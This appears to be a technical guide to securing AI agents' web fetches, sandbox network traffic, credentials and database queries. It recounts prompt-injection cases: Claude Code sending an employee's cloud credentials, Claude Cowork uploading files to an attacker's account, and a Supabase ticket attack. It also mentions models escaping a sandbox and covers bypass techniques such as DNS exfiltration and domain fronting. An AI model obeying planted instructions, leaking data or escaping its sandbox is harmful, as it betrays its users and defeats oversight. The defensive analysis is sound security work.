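LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, failed at step 6. One of its functions, which fetched a web page and split the text into sections, had a check meant to make untrusted URLs safe. OSV's *GHSA-fv5p-p927-qmxr* (2026) explains that the function checked only the first URL and then followed redirects automatically, so a public site could redirect it to an internal address. The attacker couldn't control the request headers and so couldn't reach metadata services that require special ones, but an older version of Amazon's service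 requires none.

LangChain fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2 of the package, which validates the result of each name lookup and connects only to the validated address, for redirects as well as the first request. The project also advised developers to stop using the function and fetch pages themselves. This avoids the flaw in LangChain's code, but each developer must then handle the lookup, validation and connection correctly for every request and redirect.

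OWASP warns against using denylists or regular expressions (text patterns) to prevent server-side request forgery, yet step 4 is a denylist of addresses. For an agent that reads only a few documentation sites, the host allowlist at step 2 provides most of the protection. An agent that browses the open web can't have such a list, so step 4 becomes the main protection for internal services. Permitting only public internet addresses makes this step safer, because the program then refuses any unfamiliar kind of address by default.

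### Matching a host name

Claude Code once did the comparison at step 2 incorrectly. WebFetch could load pages from a built-in list of trusted sites without asking. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) reports that Claude Code only tested whether a host name began with a trusted name. Ownership of a domain depends on the end of the name, so an attacker could register a domain and put a trusted name in front of it. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.

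Anthropic's documentation of October 2026 gives the current rules for WebFetch. Claude Code compares the host name, ignores differences between capital and small letters, and removes a final dot from both the name and the rule. A plain domain matches only itself. An asterisk acts as a wildcard, in fetches from version 2.1.172 onwards, and its meaning depends on its position:

| Rule | Matches | Does not match |
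|---|---|---|
| example.com | example.com | api.example.com |
| *.example.com | api.example.com and a.b.example.com | example.com |
| example.* | example.org | any name with two or more parts after "example." |
| * | every host | nothing |

An asterisk at the end of a domain pattern, as in `example.*`, covers only one part of a name, to keep the pattern from matching domains that an attacker could register. That protection is incomplete because different people can own example.org and example.net. Writing out each domain in an allowlist is safer.

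A WebFetch rule can also affect sandboxed shell commands. If a user allows "*" for WebFetch, Claude Code adds every host to the sandbox's allowlist. Allowing WebFetch by its bare name permits every fetch but does not change that list. The sandbox recognises only two kinds of wildcard, a bare "*" and a leading "*.", so a rule that denies "example.*" blocks matching page fetches but has no effect on sandboxed commands.

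If the sandbox's allowlist names a host without a port, the sandbox permits connections to every port on that host, including those of any administrative services it runs. IPv6 addresses can be ambiguous because they contain colons, and a colon also separates a host from its port. For example, "::1:443" could mean a single address or port 443 at the address "::1". Since version 2.1.229, users can put the address in brackets to remove the ambiguity.

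Claude Code interprets an ambiguous entry according to the list it is in. Anthropic explains that Claude Code blocks every possible reading of a denylist entry, but treats an allowlist entry as a host and port if that reading is valid and may otherwise drop it. Both rules favour refusal. But a denylist entry with no valid reading blocks nothing, so a typo can leave a host open. Claude Code has a diagnostic command that warns about ambiguous entries.

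### Allowed names with local addresses

Before version 2.1.284, the proxy for Claude Code's sandboxed commands connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. It now applies a form of steps 3 and 4, resolving each allowed name and refusing the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. These include the machine's own addresses and the cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254. Names such as "localhost" are exempt because users expect them to be local.

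The check has several deliberate gaps. It permits the private addresses that companies use on internal networks, because an administrator may have allowed an intranet site by name. But if someone has allowed every host, a stranger's domain that points to a private address would presumably pass too. The proxy also skips the check when a company's own proxy handles the connection and resolves the name. If a command uses a numerical address instead of a name, only the allowlist and the permission mode determine whether it can connect.

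Because of the check, developers who give a test site on their own machine a made-up name must now list its numerical address too, preferably with a port, since an address without one opens every service that listens there. The check protects only traffic that goes through the sandbox's proxy, which excludes WebFetch requests.

### OpenAI's check for known URLs

ChatGPT has to fetch pages from all over the web, and OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites wasn't enough. Many reputable sites have redirects, so a link can begin at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. A short list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, and people would learn to ignore the warnings. Checking every redirect solves the first problem but produces even more warnings, because it also flags harmless links that redirect to sites outside the list.

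The safeguard OpenAI described in January 2026 checks the exact URL instead of the site. A crawler (a program that explores the public web) builds an index of URLs without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent fetches a URL automatically, OpenAI looks for it in the index and allows the fetch if it is there. Otherwise, OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

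A URL that a web crawler has already indexed was public, so it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. Allowing only indexed URLs can stop even an attacker who owns the site, because adding a secret to a URL produces one that the crawler has never seen. The index is in effect a very large allowlist of complete URLs. This approach suits a company with its own web index better than a small developer without one.

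OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism "Safe Url" and says it also covers page visits in the Atlas browser and in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. According to OpenAI, the model refuses in most known attacks of this kind, and the safeguard is meant for the rest. Outside researchers reported one attack in 2025 that was hidden in a plausible work email and succeeded in 50% of tests with a particular request.

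OpenAI promises only to prevent data from leaking unnoticed through the URL itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or instructions to the model, and a site can try to deceive the user.

### Remaining leaks and suggested repairs

Johann Rehberger reported the image problem in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft responded to the same report in May 2023 with a browser rule that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images. Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI added a first URL check in December 2023 but left it out of its macOS and iOS apps. He calls OpenAI's newer check a significant improvement but says some leakage remains.

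An agent that fetches only public addresses can still leak information through its choice of pages, because a site's owner can see which pages the agent fetched and in what order. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. Each choice reveals little, so the method works better for stealing a short secret than a long document.

Rehberger suggests that OpenAI either cache each response for a few minutes, so that repeated requests don't reach the site, or stop an agent from visiting the same URL twice in a session. Both would limit how often an attacker could reuse a page, but some data could still get out through visits to different pages. Blocking repeat visits could also interfere with tasks such as watching a page for changes, while caching would only delay the update. Rehberger hadn't tested whether OpenAI already did either. He also warns that OpenAI's developers may not know about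 the check and may leave it out of new features, as happened with the apps.

Anthropic's fetch tool for developers uses a different test for known URLs. *Web fetch tool* states that Claude may fetch only URLs that the user supplied or that came from earlier searches or fetches. This rule needs no index and stops the model from adding a secret to a URL. But Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher had found a gap, because links inside a fetched page also counted as known. An attacker could therefore put several links on a page and learn something from which one the agent followed.

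Under both tests, data can still leak through the model's choice of which page to fetch. OpenAI's index limits the attacker to pages that a crawler has already found, while a test that accepts links from fetched pages lets the attacker's site generate new ones during the attack. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and suggests limiting the number of fetches, restricting the domains, or turning the tool off where data theft is a concern.

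### Reading only stored pages

A stricter option is to make no live requests. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to pages that OpenAI has already stored. No live request then leaves OpenAI's network, so outside sites get no request they could log and learn from, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also requires its own staff's copies of Codex to use stored pages for web searches.

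Users give up several features for Lockdown Mode's protection. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that search results may be outdated or missing, and that ChatGPT no longer shows web images in ordinary replies or downloads files. Deep Research and Agent Mode don't work. OpenAI introduced the mode for a small group of people who need extra protection and said most users don't need it. By June 2026 it had still made the mode available on free and paid personal plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

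OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that the mode is meant to block only the final stage of data theft. A stored page or an uploaded file can still contain a prompt injection, which may make the answer wrong.

### Choosing between the options

Systems often rely on user confirmation where the other controls fall short. It works best when the warning shows the full URL, as OpenAI's does, because the user may notice a name or an email address in it. Lan and colleagues doubt that people can judge requests with a technical-sounding purpose, such as testing the connection, and argue that asking about every request would make an agent much less useful.

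| Option | Main protection | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain list | Stops requests to unlisted sites | Leaks through a listed site that attackers can use or have taken over | Most of the web is unavailable, and someone must maintain the list |
| Known-URL check | Stops new addresses that contain private data | Small leaks through the choice of page | Needs an index or a record of earlier results, and interrupts some harmless fetches |
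| Stored pages only | Stops live requests to outside sites | Hostile or false text in stored pages | Pages may be old or missing, and some features stop working |
| User confirmation | Stops requests that the user recognises as wrong | Mistaken or careless approval | Interrupts the user and prevents unattended work |

A domain list suits an agent with a narrow job, such as looking up the documentation of a few libraries. A known-URL check is more practical for general browsing, and stored pages are worth the inconvenience when the conversation contains data that must not leak. Any option that makes live requests still needs the address checks in steps 3 to 6. A listed site or a known URL can redirect to an internal service, and a user who approves a link can't see which address its domain name resolves to.

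A link to a shared document may work for anyone who has it, so its owner will want to keep it out of every public index. The known-URL check therefore can't distinguish it from a link that an attacker has built around stolen data, and the user has to decide whether to allow the fetch.

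## Network traffic from sandboxed programs

Programs started by a shell command can open network connections that the command's text doesn't reveal. Sandboxes for coding agents therefore block these programs' direct network access and let them connect only through a proxy that checks each destination against an allowlist.

### Removing the direct route

According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code's sandbox runs commands on Linux in a separate network environment with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. Claude Code passes the proxy's address to programs through environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts.

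A program can ignore these variables, but its connection then fails because the sandbox provides no other route. Without the sandbox, a program that ignored them could connect directly.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from November 2026, applies this design to containers. The operator starts the container with no network and adds a single socket, a channel to a proxy on the host machine. In a cloud data centre, the operator can put the agents on a private network with no internet gateway and set the firewall to block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

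The sandbox also has to block name lookups. To find the address of a named host, a program normally queries DNS, the internet's directory of names, and the query can carry data to whoever runs the domain's name server. The "Sandbox" mode of Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, left these lookups open. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, the security company BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, then withdrew it and later decided to change the documentation instead. It now recommends another mode to customers who need stricter isolation. Claude Code avoids the problem for traffic through its proxy, because the proxy looks up a name only after checking it against the allowlist and finding it permitted.

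### One package download

Suppose the agent runs "npm install" to download the libraries that a JavaScript project needs.

1. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox, with the variables that point to the proxy.
2. The package manager, npm, connects to the proxy and asks for a connection to registry.npmjs.org, the public package registry.
3. The proxy compares this name with its lists of denied and allowed domains. If the name is on neither list, the command waits inside the sandbox for a decision.
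4. Once the name has passed, the proxy looks up its address, refuses local addresses as described earlier, and connects.
5. The package manager and the registry set up an encrypted connection through the proxy, which relays the data without reading it.
6. The package manager unpacks the libraries. Some of them may run installation scripts, which stay in the sandbox and have the same single route out.

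If the user answers "Yes" at step 3, every later command in the session can also reach the host. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a WebFetch rule that allows the host in future sessions too. That rule also lets the page-fetching tool load the site without asking.

Auto mode grants less access. Since version 2.1.271, the model has listed the extra hosts that a command needs, and the reviewing model judges the list together with the command. The permission ends when the command finishes. If the command tries to reach a host that isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the connection, and the model can run the command again with a longer list. An organisation can avoid these decisions by making the allowlist strict, so that the proxy refuses every host not on the allowlist.

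### Programs that cannot use the proxy

Many common tools, including curl, npm and git over HTTPS, use the proxy variables. Plain ssh (a program for logging in to other computers) and most database drivers try to connect directly, which fails even if the host is on the allowlist. The sandbox also blocks traffic that doesn't use TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, so "ping" doesn't work.

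The resulting error looks like a network fault, for example "Network is unreachable". A user might reasonably add the host to the allowlist, see no change, and conclude that the sandbox must be turned off. For a database client, Anthropic's documentation recommends excluding the command from the sandbox, which removes every sandbox limit on that command to allow one connection. Its example excludes a single script and asks the user before each run. The user has to read the script each time, in case the agent has edited it.

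Git over SSH works on Linux once the user allows the host, because Claude Code sends it through the proxy. It fails on macOS, but the user can switch the repository to HTTPS.

Access to services on the developer's own computer is harder to control. A macOS setting lets sandboxed commands connect to them, but it opens every local port. A command could then connect to a debugger that requires no password and use it to run instructions outside the sandbox. On Linux the setting has no effect, so a test that needs a database on the host has to run outside the sandbox.

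Another design makes the proxy invisible to the program. Vercel, a cloud company, runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine and keeps the firewall on the host. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that Linux redirects every outgoing TCP connection and name lookup through this firewall, so programs need no proxy settings. Database drivers benefit most from this. According to Vercel's September 2026 documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, the firewall supports Postgres, a widely used database system, as long as the client encrypts the connection.

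The firewall reads the host name from the start of an encrypted connection and compares it with its allowlist. For unencrypted traffic, an operator has to allow a range of IP addresses instead. Any program in the sandbox can then reach any address in that range, regardless of the domain rules. If a policy allows address ranges but no domains, name lookups are also unrestricted.

### What a proxy can know without decrypting

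Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. A proxy that doesn't decrypt it can record the host name, IP address, port, time and amount of data. It can't read the page requested, the account used or the content, so it can't tell a package download from an upload of the user's files, except perhaps by guessing from the amount of data.

The program in the sandbox supplies the host name, so it can name an approved site when it connects but ask for a different one inside the encrypted request. This is called domain fronting, and it is possible because large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines. It works only if the network behind the approved name accepts the mismatch, and Vercel notes that many providers reject it. Vercel recommends allowing narrow, single-purpose hosts whose machines don't serve other sites.

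To read encrypted traffic, the proxy presents its own certificate to the program in place of the website's, decrypts the request, examines or changes it, and encrypts it again for the real site. The operator can then write rules about paths, methods and headers. Vercel's firewall can also overwrite the host name inside the request with the approved one, which prevents domain fronting.

Such rules are easy to misread. In Vercel's system, a rule that adds a password to certain requests doesn't block the others, which still reach the approved site without the password. To block them, the operator has to add a final rule that rejects any request the earlier rules didn't match.

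If a proxy decrypts traffic, every program in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate authority (the issuer of its certificates), and programs that keep their own list of authorities need separate configuration. The proxy also handles passwords and private data in readable form, so a flaw in it can expose them. To limit this risk, Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains whose rules require it and creates a separate authority for each sandbox.

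Claude Code doesn't decrypt network traffic by default. An experimental setting turns on decryption so that the proxy can insert credentials, but it doesn't add content filtering. A company that wants content filtering can supply its own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent through that proxy, so the company has to rebuild any of these it needs.

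Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported in October that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let agents leak data past the allowlist. According to AIR, Vercel needed time to develop a patch because it was unclear how to fix the flaw.

### Data that leaves through an approved domain

An allowlist works well at stopping programs from sending data to unapproved hosts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prepared prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the defences that look for suspicious input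 had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the transfer.

An outside researcher reported a case to Anthropic in which data was sent to an approved host. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with access to one folder chosen by the user. Its allowlist has to include api.anthropic.com because the product depends on it. In the researcher's test, a file in that folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

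Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits every function the domain offers. It had previously regarded the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but approving its own API had also allowed file uploads to anybody's Anthropic account.

Anthropic couldn't remove the domain, so it added a check on the account. A proxy inside the virtual machine now decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects any other key, such as one planted in a file. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the program's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

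The proxy's position inside the virtual machine is also a weakness, because code that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. Anderson's first requirement rules out such tampering. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork, and only two of them would survive such a takeover.

Anthropic's custom proxy applied its rule correctly, and a mature commercial proxy with the same allowlist would also have let the upload through. Anthropic presents the case as a warning about custom software, because its own proxy failed while the standard components held, but the more useful lesson is about what the rule checked.

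The same problem affects any site where strangers can open accounts. Anthropic's sandbox documentation warns that allowing github.com can make data exfiltration possible. For file storage, Tuttle recommends allowing one storage area instead of a cloud provider's whole network.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

An agent often needs a key to log in to a service. If the key is in a file or an environment variable inside the sandbox, every program there can read it and send it to any approved domain, and anyone who steals it can keep using it after the sandbox has stopped. Several products therefore keep the key outside the sandbox and have the proxy add it to requests.

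Claude Code can do this with placeholders:

1. The user marks a credential as masked and names the hosts that may receive it.
2. Sandboxed commands get a meaningless placeholder, which is different in each session.
3. A command puts the placeholder in its request, as it would the real key.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and, if the destination is one of the named hosts, replaces the placeholder with the real key.

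A program that sends the placeholder elsewhere reveals nothing useful. If decryption is off, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails without exposing the key. But if the user doesn't specify which hosts should get the key, the proxy sends the real key whenever a program sends the placeholder to any host on the allowlist. If the user sets a search pattern to mask part of a file and it matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the whole file readable on Linux by default. A stricter option blocks the file instead.

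For some services, such as AWS, the proxy has to do more than substitute the real key. AWS requests carry a signature calculated from the secret key and the request's contents, so the proxy has to re-sign them with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads, and those fail. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but not files, so it blocks access to any file that is set to be masked.

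A placeholder isn't always necessary. Cloudflare (2026), which also sells sandboxes for agents, lets developers write a small function that runs outside the sandbox and adds a token to every request for a named host. Vercel's firewall does much the same, and can be set to add the key only for certain paths and methods. These limits matter because an agent that can't copy a key can still use it. If the key permits deletion, a compromised agent can delete things for as long as the session lasts.

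The protection also depends on who decides where a key may go. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* (November 2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes: once a developer had approved an add-on, it could send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0. Claude Code guards against a similar risk by ignoring masking entries in a repository's settings files.

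### Anthropic's git proxy

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers and keeps the user's GitHub token hidden from the programs inside. When it launched in October 2025, Anthropic explained that git inside the machine logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the operation, including the branch that a push would change, before it attaches the user's real token and sends the request to GitHub.

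Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* gives the current limits. The agent can push only to the session's working branch, but cloning and fetching work normally. GitHub API requests reach only repositories the user has attached to the session, so a setup script can't download a published release from any other repository.

These checks prevent the kind of upload that succeeded in Cowork, because an attacker's repository isn't attached to the session. They don't scan pushed files for secrets, so if the attached repository is public, the agent can still publish private data by pushing it to the permitted branch.

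The git proxy is also separate from the session's general network setting. Setting network access to "None" restricts only the session's own network. The agent can still use GitHub, Anthropic's API, and any enabled connectors (links to outside services), because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* uses a similar restriction, allowing write access to only one repository. After a refusal, the agent reads the reasons and drafts a new policy. The user should then confirm that the draft grants only the expected access. The most important detail to check is the repository's name.

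### Choosing destinations for a build job

Suppose a company wants an agent to build and test a private JavaScript project. A git proxy handles the source code, so the sandbox needs outside access only to download packages. Someone might allow github.com as well as the package registry because a few packages are hosted on GitHub. The default "Trusted" level in Claude Code on the web is similarly broad, since it includes package registries, GitHub and cloud services. The company can instead select "Custom" and list only the hosts it needs.

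| Destination | What it admits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broad domain: github.com | Downloads from, and uploads to, accounts that anyone can open | Very little work |
| Narrow host: registry.npmjs.org | Public packages, but also the publishing of new ones | Packages hosted elsewhere need another source |
| Internal mirror: a company server with copies of packages | Only what the company's server offers | Someone must run, update and secure the server |

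Allowing only the narrow host is a clear improvement, but it leaves a smaller version of Cowork's problem, because anyone with an account can publish new packages to the registry. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can allow downloads and block everything else.

The company can give the agent a read-only account on a mirror and scan packages before the agent gets them. Claude Code's local-address check doesn't block the company's private addresses, and the mirror's allowlist entry should name the port. A mirror that fetches missing packages on request is still connected to the internet, and Tuttle warns that a trusted package service can become a relay. The mirror's software can also have flaws. According to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026), OpenAI models escaped a sandbox in July 2026 partly by exploiting flaws in a self-hosted package repository.

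The job doesn't need access to the package source all the time, whichever one the company picks. Vercel's firewall can change its rules while a sandbox runs, so the job can install packages first and then close the network before running any code the agent wrote. If the change fails, the old rules may still apply, so the job should stop. Installation scripts run while the network is open, so it's safer to install from the list of dependencies before copying the private source code into the sandbox.

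For this project, a mirror with a fixed set of packages is the best choice if the company already runs one. Setting one up for a single project is probably not worth the effort, and allowing the registry's host with a download-only rule is a reasonable substitute. An open-source project's code is already public, so the project could use the registry without that rule if the sandbox holds no credentials or other private data.

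## Database queries

If a developer gives an agent's query tool the same database account that the rest of the application uses, the agent may be able to read and change every record. The tool often runs outside the sandbox, partly because most database drivers can't use the sandbox's web proxy, so the tool or the database has to limit the agent's access.

Three designs are common. The developer can write the queries and let the model fill in values. The model can write its own queries in SQL, the standard database language, and a parser can check them before they run. The model's SQL can also run under an account with few permissions. Many systems combine these designs.

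### Attacks and defences in 2023

SQL injection is an old flaw in which a program treats a visitor's input as part of a database command. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) examined a version in which the visitor persuades a model to write the harmful command. They built a job-listings site with a LangChain chatbot whose database account could run any statement on any table.

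Six of the seven attacks succeeded in all 30 trials of each setup reported. The seventh, which made the chatbot give a false answer, succeeded in 60% of trials with one type of chatbot and in all trials with the other. Prompt instructions that forbade database changes or limited what the chatbot could read didn't stop the attacks. LangChain's limit on the number of rows was also just a sentence in the prompt.

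These success rates say little about current models, since most of the trials used GPT-3.5. The four defences are still relevant:

| Defence | What it stopped | Added time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Deleting or changing records | Negligible | The chatbot can still read other users' records |
| Parser that rewrites queries | Reading other users' records | 1.87 ms | Covers only the tables that the developer lists |
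| User's data placed in the prompt in advance | Reading other users' records | 0.7 ms | Large amounts of data are expensive or don't fit |
| Second model that inspects results | Attacks planted in database records | About 0.4 s | An attacker may deceive the second model too |

Together the defences stopped all seven attacks, but Pedro and colleagues tested them only against those attacks. The false-answer attack needed no forbidden query, so only the second model stopped it. PostgreSQL 14, which they used for the job site, could already restrict access to individual columns and rows, although they wrote that permissions apply only to whole tables. The database could therefore have done much of what the parser did.

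### Fixed queries

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases lets a developer list the permitted queries in a configuration file. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools.) The model chooses a query and supplies its parameters. The database receives the parameters separately from the query's text, so it treats them as plain values even if they contain SQL.

Letting the model run only listed queries prevents it from reading tables or changing data except through those queries. It also makes costs predictable. Vermorel, in *Custom Parameterized MCP Queries*, warns that a model with open SQL access can run up costs by running broad queries on large tables.

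An agent limited to listed queries can't answer a question that none of them covers. Developers can make the queries more flexible without letting the model write arbitrary SQL. Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples* shows tools that accept values from a fixed list and column names that the software checks against the table.

A fixed query can still return another person's data. If it finds orders by customer number and the model supplies the number, it can return any customer's orders. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes "Authenticated Parameters", which take their values from the user's login token instead of from the model.

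### SQL checked by a parser

A parser breaks a query into its parts so that the harness can check them against rules. The rules might allow only one statement at a time, limit queries to a few named tables and forbid changes to data. Within these rules, the model can write queries to answer questions that the developer didn't foresee. The harness can also enforce rules that are hard to set through database permissions, such as requiring a date range in every search of a large table.

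The parser may reject harmless queries that use unusual syntax, and someone has to update it when the database changes. For example, PostgreSQL 19 added a command called REPACK (PostgreSQL, 2026). A parser with an allowlist of commands rejects REPACK until someone adds it to the list, but a parser with a denylist written before version 19 allows it.

Checking that a query looks like a SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, gives weak protection. In PostgreSQL, a query whose main part is a SELECT can begin with a clause that deletes records. It can also create a table or call a function that changes data. EXPLAIN ANALYZE, which reports how a statement runs, also executes the statement. A good parser can recognise most of these forms, but it can't detect whether a function changes data, because the query contains the function's name and not its code.

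PostgreSQL refuses to delete from a table if the agent's account lacks permission, however the query is written, because it checks permissions after working out which table the query refers to. The main exception is a "security definer" function, which runs with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. By default, PostgreSQL lets every account call new functions, so an administrator should revoke that permission for any security definer function that the agent doesn't need.

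### SQL under a restricted account

With this design, the model can write any query, and the database rejects any that the account isn't permitted to run. This is the most flexible of the three designs, and it doesn't depend on a separate program interpreting SQL the same way the database does. However, the agent can read everything the account can read, and a permitted query may still be slow or return a huge result. The account also has to be set up with some care.

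In PostgreSQL, accounts are called roles. An administrator creates a role that owns nothing and grants it only the rights it needs. A grant can cover a whole table or selected columns. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a user who may not read the password column gets "permission denied" when requesting the whole table, but can read the permitted columns. Rights granted to "PUBLIC" apply to every role, so the administrator has to check those too.

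The administrator can also create a view, which is a stored query that works like a table. For example, a view could contain only orders from the past year, and the administrator could give the agent's role access to the view but not to the underlying table. By default, a view reads the table with its owner's rights, which may bypass restrictions on the caller. Since PostgreSQL 15, the "security_invoker" option makes the view use the caller's rights instead. The caller then needs access to the table itself, so the view alone no longer hides the older orders.

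PostgreSQL's row-level security limits which rows of a table each role can read or change. The administrator turns it on for a table and writes policies, which contain conditions that PostgreSQL tests for each row. A policy can have one condition for the existing rows a role can access and another for what the role may write. If row-level security is on but the table has no policy, ordinary roles can't see or change any rows.

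Several details can undermine row-level security:

- Superusers and roles with the "BYPASSRLS" attribute always bypass it. The table's owner normally does too, unless the administrator forces the policies to apply to the owner.
- Ordinary policies are permissive, so a row is available if any one of them allows it. Adding such a policy can therefore expose more rows. A restrictive policy can only narrow access, because every restrictive policy must allow the row.
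- The policies don't apply to operations on a whole table, such as TRUNCATE, which empties it. The role must lack the separate permission for these.
- Checks for duplicate values bypass the policies. Someone who can add records may therefore learn that a hidden value exists when the database rejects a duplicate. A role that can only read avoids this leak.

A row policy usually hides data without an error, whereas a missing privilege causes one. An agent may therefore tell a customer that an order doesn't exist when the agent's database role doesn't have access to it. The tool's description should warn the model that results may be incomplete.

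A read-only transaction provides another barrier. According to the PostgreSQL 18.2 manual page *SET TRANSACTION*, it refuses commands that insert, update or delete records in permanent tables, or that change the database's structure or permissions, but it "does not prevent all writes to disk". Commands in a session can also override a read-only default, so if the model can send those commands, the default protects against mistakes but not reliably against attacks.

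PostgreSQL's "statement_timeout" setting cancels statements that run too long, but an ordinary role can change it for its own session. The query tool can enforce a firmer limit by keeping its own timer and cancelling the query from outside the session. PostgreSQL has no setting that limits how many rows a role can read, so the tool should also stop accepting results after a certain number of rows. Databricks documents a similar setup for document searches, in which the model writes the query and the developer sets the maximum number of results. The tool also needs to limit the total size of the results, because a query can combine thousands of records into one row.

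The database software also has flaws. An update on 12 November 2026 fixed 52 vulnerabilities in PostgreSQL (PostgreSQL, 2026). One let a command remove restrictive row policies from tables that the user didn't own. Another let an INSERT command read or change rows that a view's condition should have excluded. The update was the last for version 14, so anyone still using it will have to upgrade to receive later fixes.

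### Shared accounts

Many applications use one database account for all their users and rely on their own code to separate the users' data. If a model writes the queries, that separation may disappear. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes an attacker who is only an outside visitor to a website but can use a chatbot's full access to the database.

An assistant can expose restricted data without being attacked. *Relevance Is Not Permission* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an internal assistant when bonuses are due. The assistant searches for passages with a similar meaning and finds part of a pay review intended only for the personnel department. The search works correctly, but nothing checks what the employee is allowed to read. Kumar uses row-level security to prevent this, but warns that filtering can leave a search with one result instead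 of ten.

The database must identify the user to apply the right policy. The application can log in with a separate role for each user, or it can use one role and record the user's verified identity in a session setting that the row policies read. Jovanović (2026) warns in *PostgreSQL Row-Level Security With EF Core and Npgsql* that row-level security works only if the application connects with the right role. According to Tessl, a common reason for failure is that the application's role owns the tables and so bypasses the policies.

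A session setting can hold the user's identity when queries are fixed, because the model can't change it. This is risky when the model writes SQL, because PostgreSQL lets ordinary roles change custom settings, even through a function call inside a SELECT. An attacker could get the model to replace one user's identity with another's. Separate login roles avoid this if no role can switch to another. With many users, the application can instead supply a signed identity that the policy verifies, and the signing key must be kept where the agent's role can't read it.

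Passing on the user's identity doesn't help much if the user can see everything. Willison (2025) describes a weakness in the MCP server from Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. A developer asks a coding agent to read a customer's support ticket, and the ticket contains a prompt injection. The agent then copies private data into a reply that the customer can read. The developer is entitled to see the data, so a policy based on the developer's identity would allow the query, even though the agent needs fewer rights than the developer for this task.

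Supabase offers several ways to reduce those rights, according to its documentation:

- Read-only mode runs every query as a read-only PostgreSQL user. In the ticket example, the agent could still read the private data but couldn't write it into the reply.
- Project scoping limits the agent to one project and removes the tools for managing the account.
- Feature groups let the developer leave out whole sets of tools, such as those that deploy code.

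The developer has to choose these restrictions. Without them, the agent gets every tool group except file storage, including a tool that changes the database's structure. Read-only mode and project scoping are set in the server's address, which is stored in the agent's configuration, so an agent that can edit that configuration might be able to remove them.

Supabase advises developers not to connect the server to production data or offer it to customers, because it works with the developer's permissions. The server also adds text to query results that discourages the model from following instructions in them, but Supabase acknowledges this isn't foolproof.

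### Invented example: a shop's support assistant

A hypothetical shop's database has one row for each of its 40,000 customers, 200,000 orders and 25,000 internal notes about suspected fraud, which makes 265,000 rows in total. A customer with five orders asks the support assistant about a late parcel. The assistant needs at most six rows, one for the customer and five for the orders.

The table shows how many rows the model could eventually read if a prompt injection made it try to read as many as possible, assuming that the controls work as intended and nothing limits the number of queries.

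| Design | Rows exposed |
|---|---:|
| Fixed query, with the customer number supplied by the model | 240,000 |
| Fixed query, with the customer number taken from the login | 6 |
| Parser that accepts any SELECT, with an account that can read everything | 265,000 |
| Parser that limits customers and orders to the current user, but ignores other tables | 25,006 |
| Parser that does the same and refuses other tables | 6 |
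| Restricted account that can read customers and orders | 240,000 |
| Restricted account with row policies based on a verified login | 6 |

All three designs can limit the exposure to six rows, but each can also fail badly. The result depends mostly on whether the software takes the customer's identity from the login or lets the model choose it.

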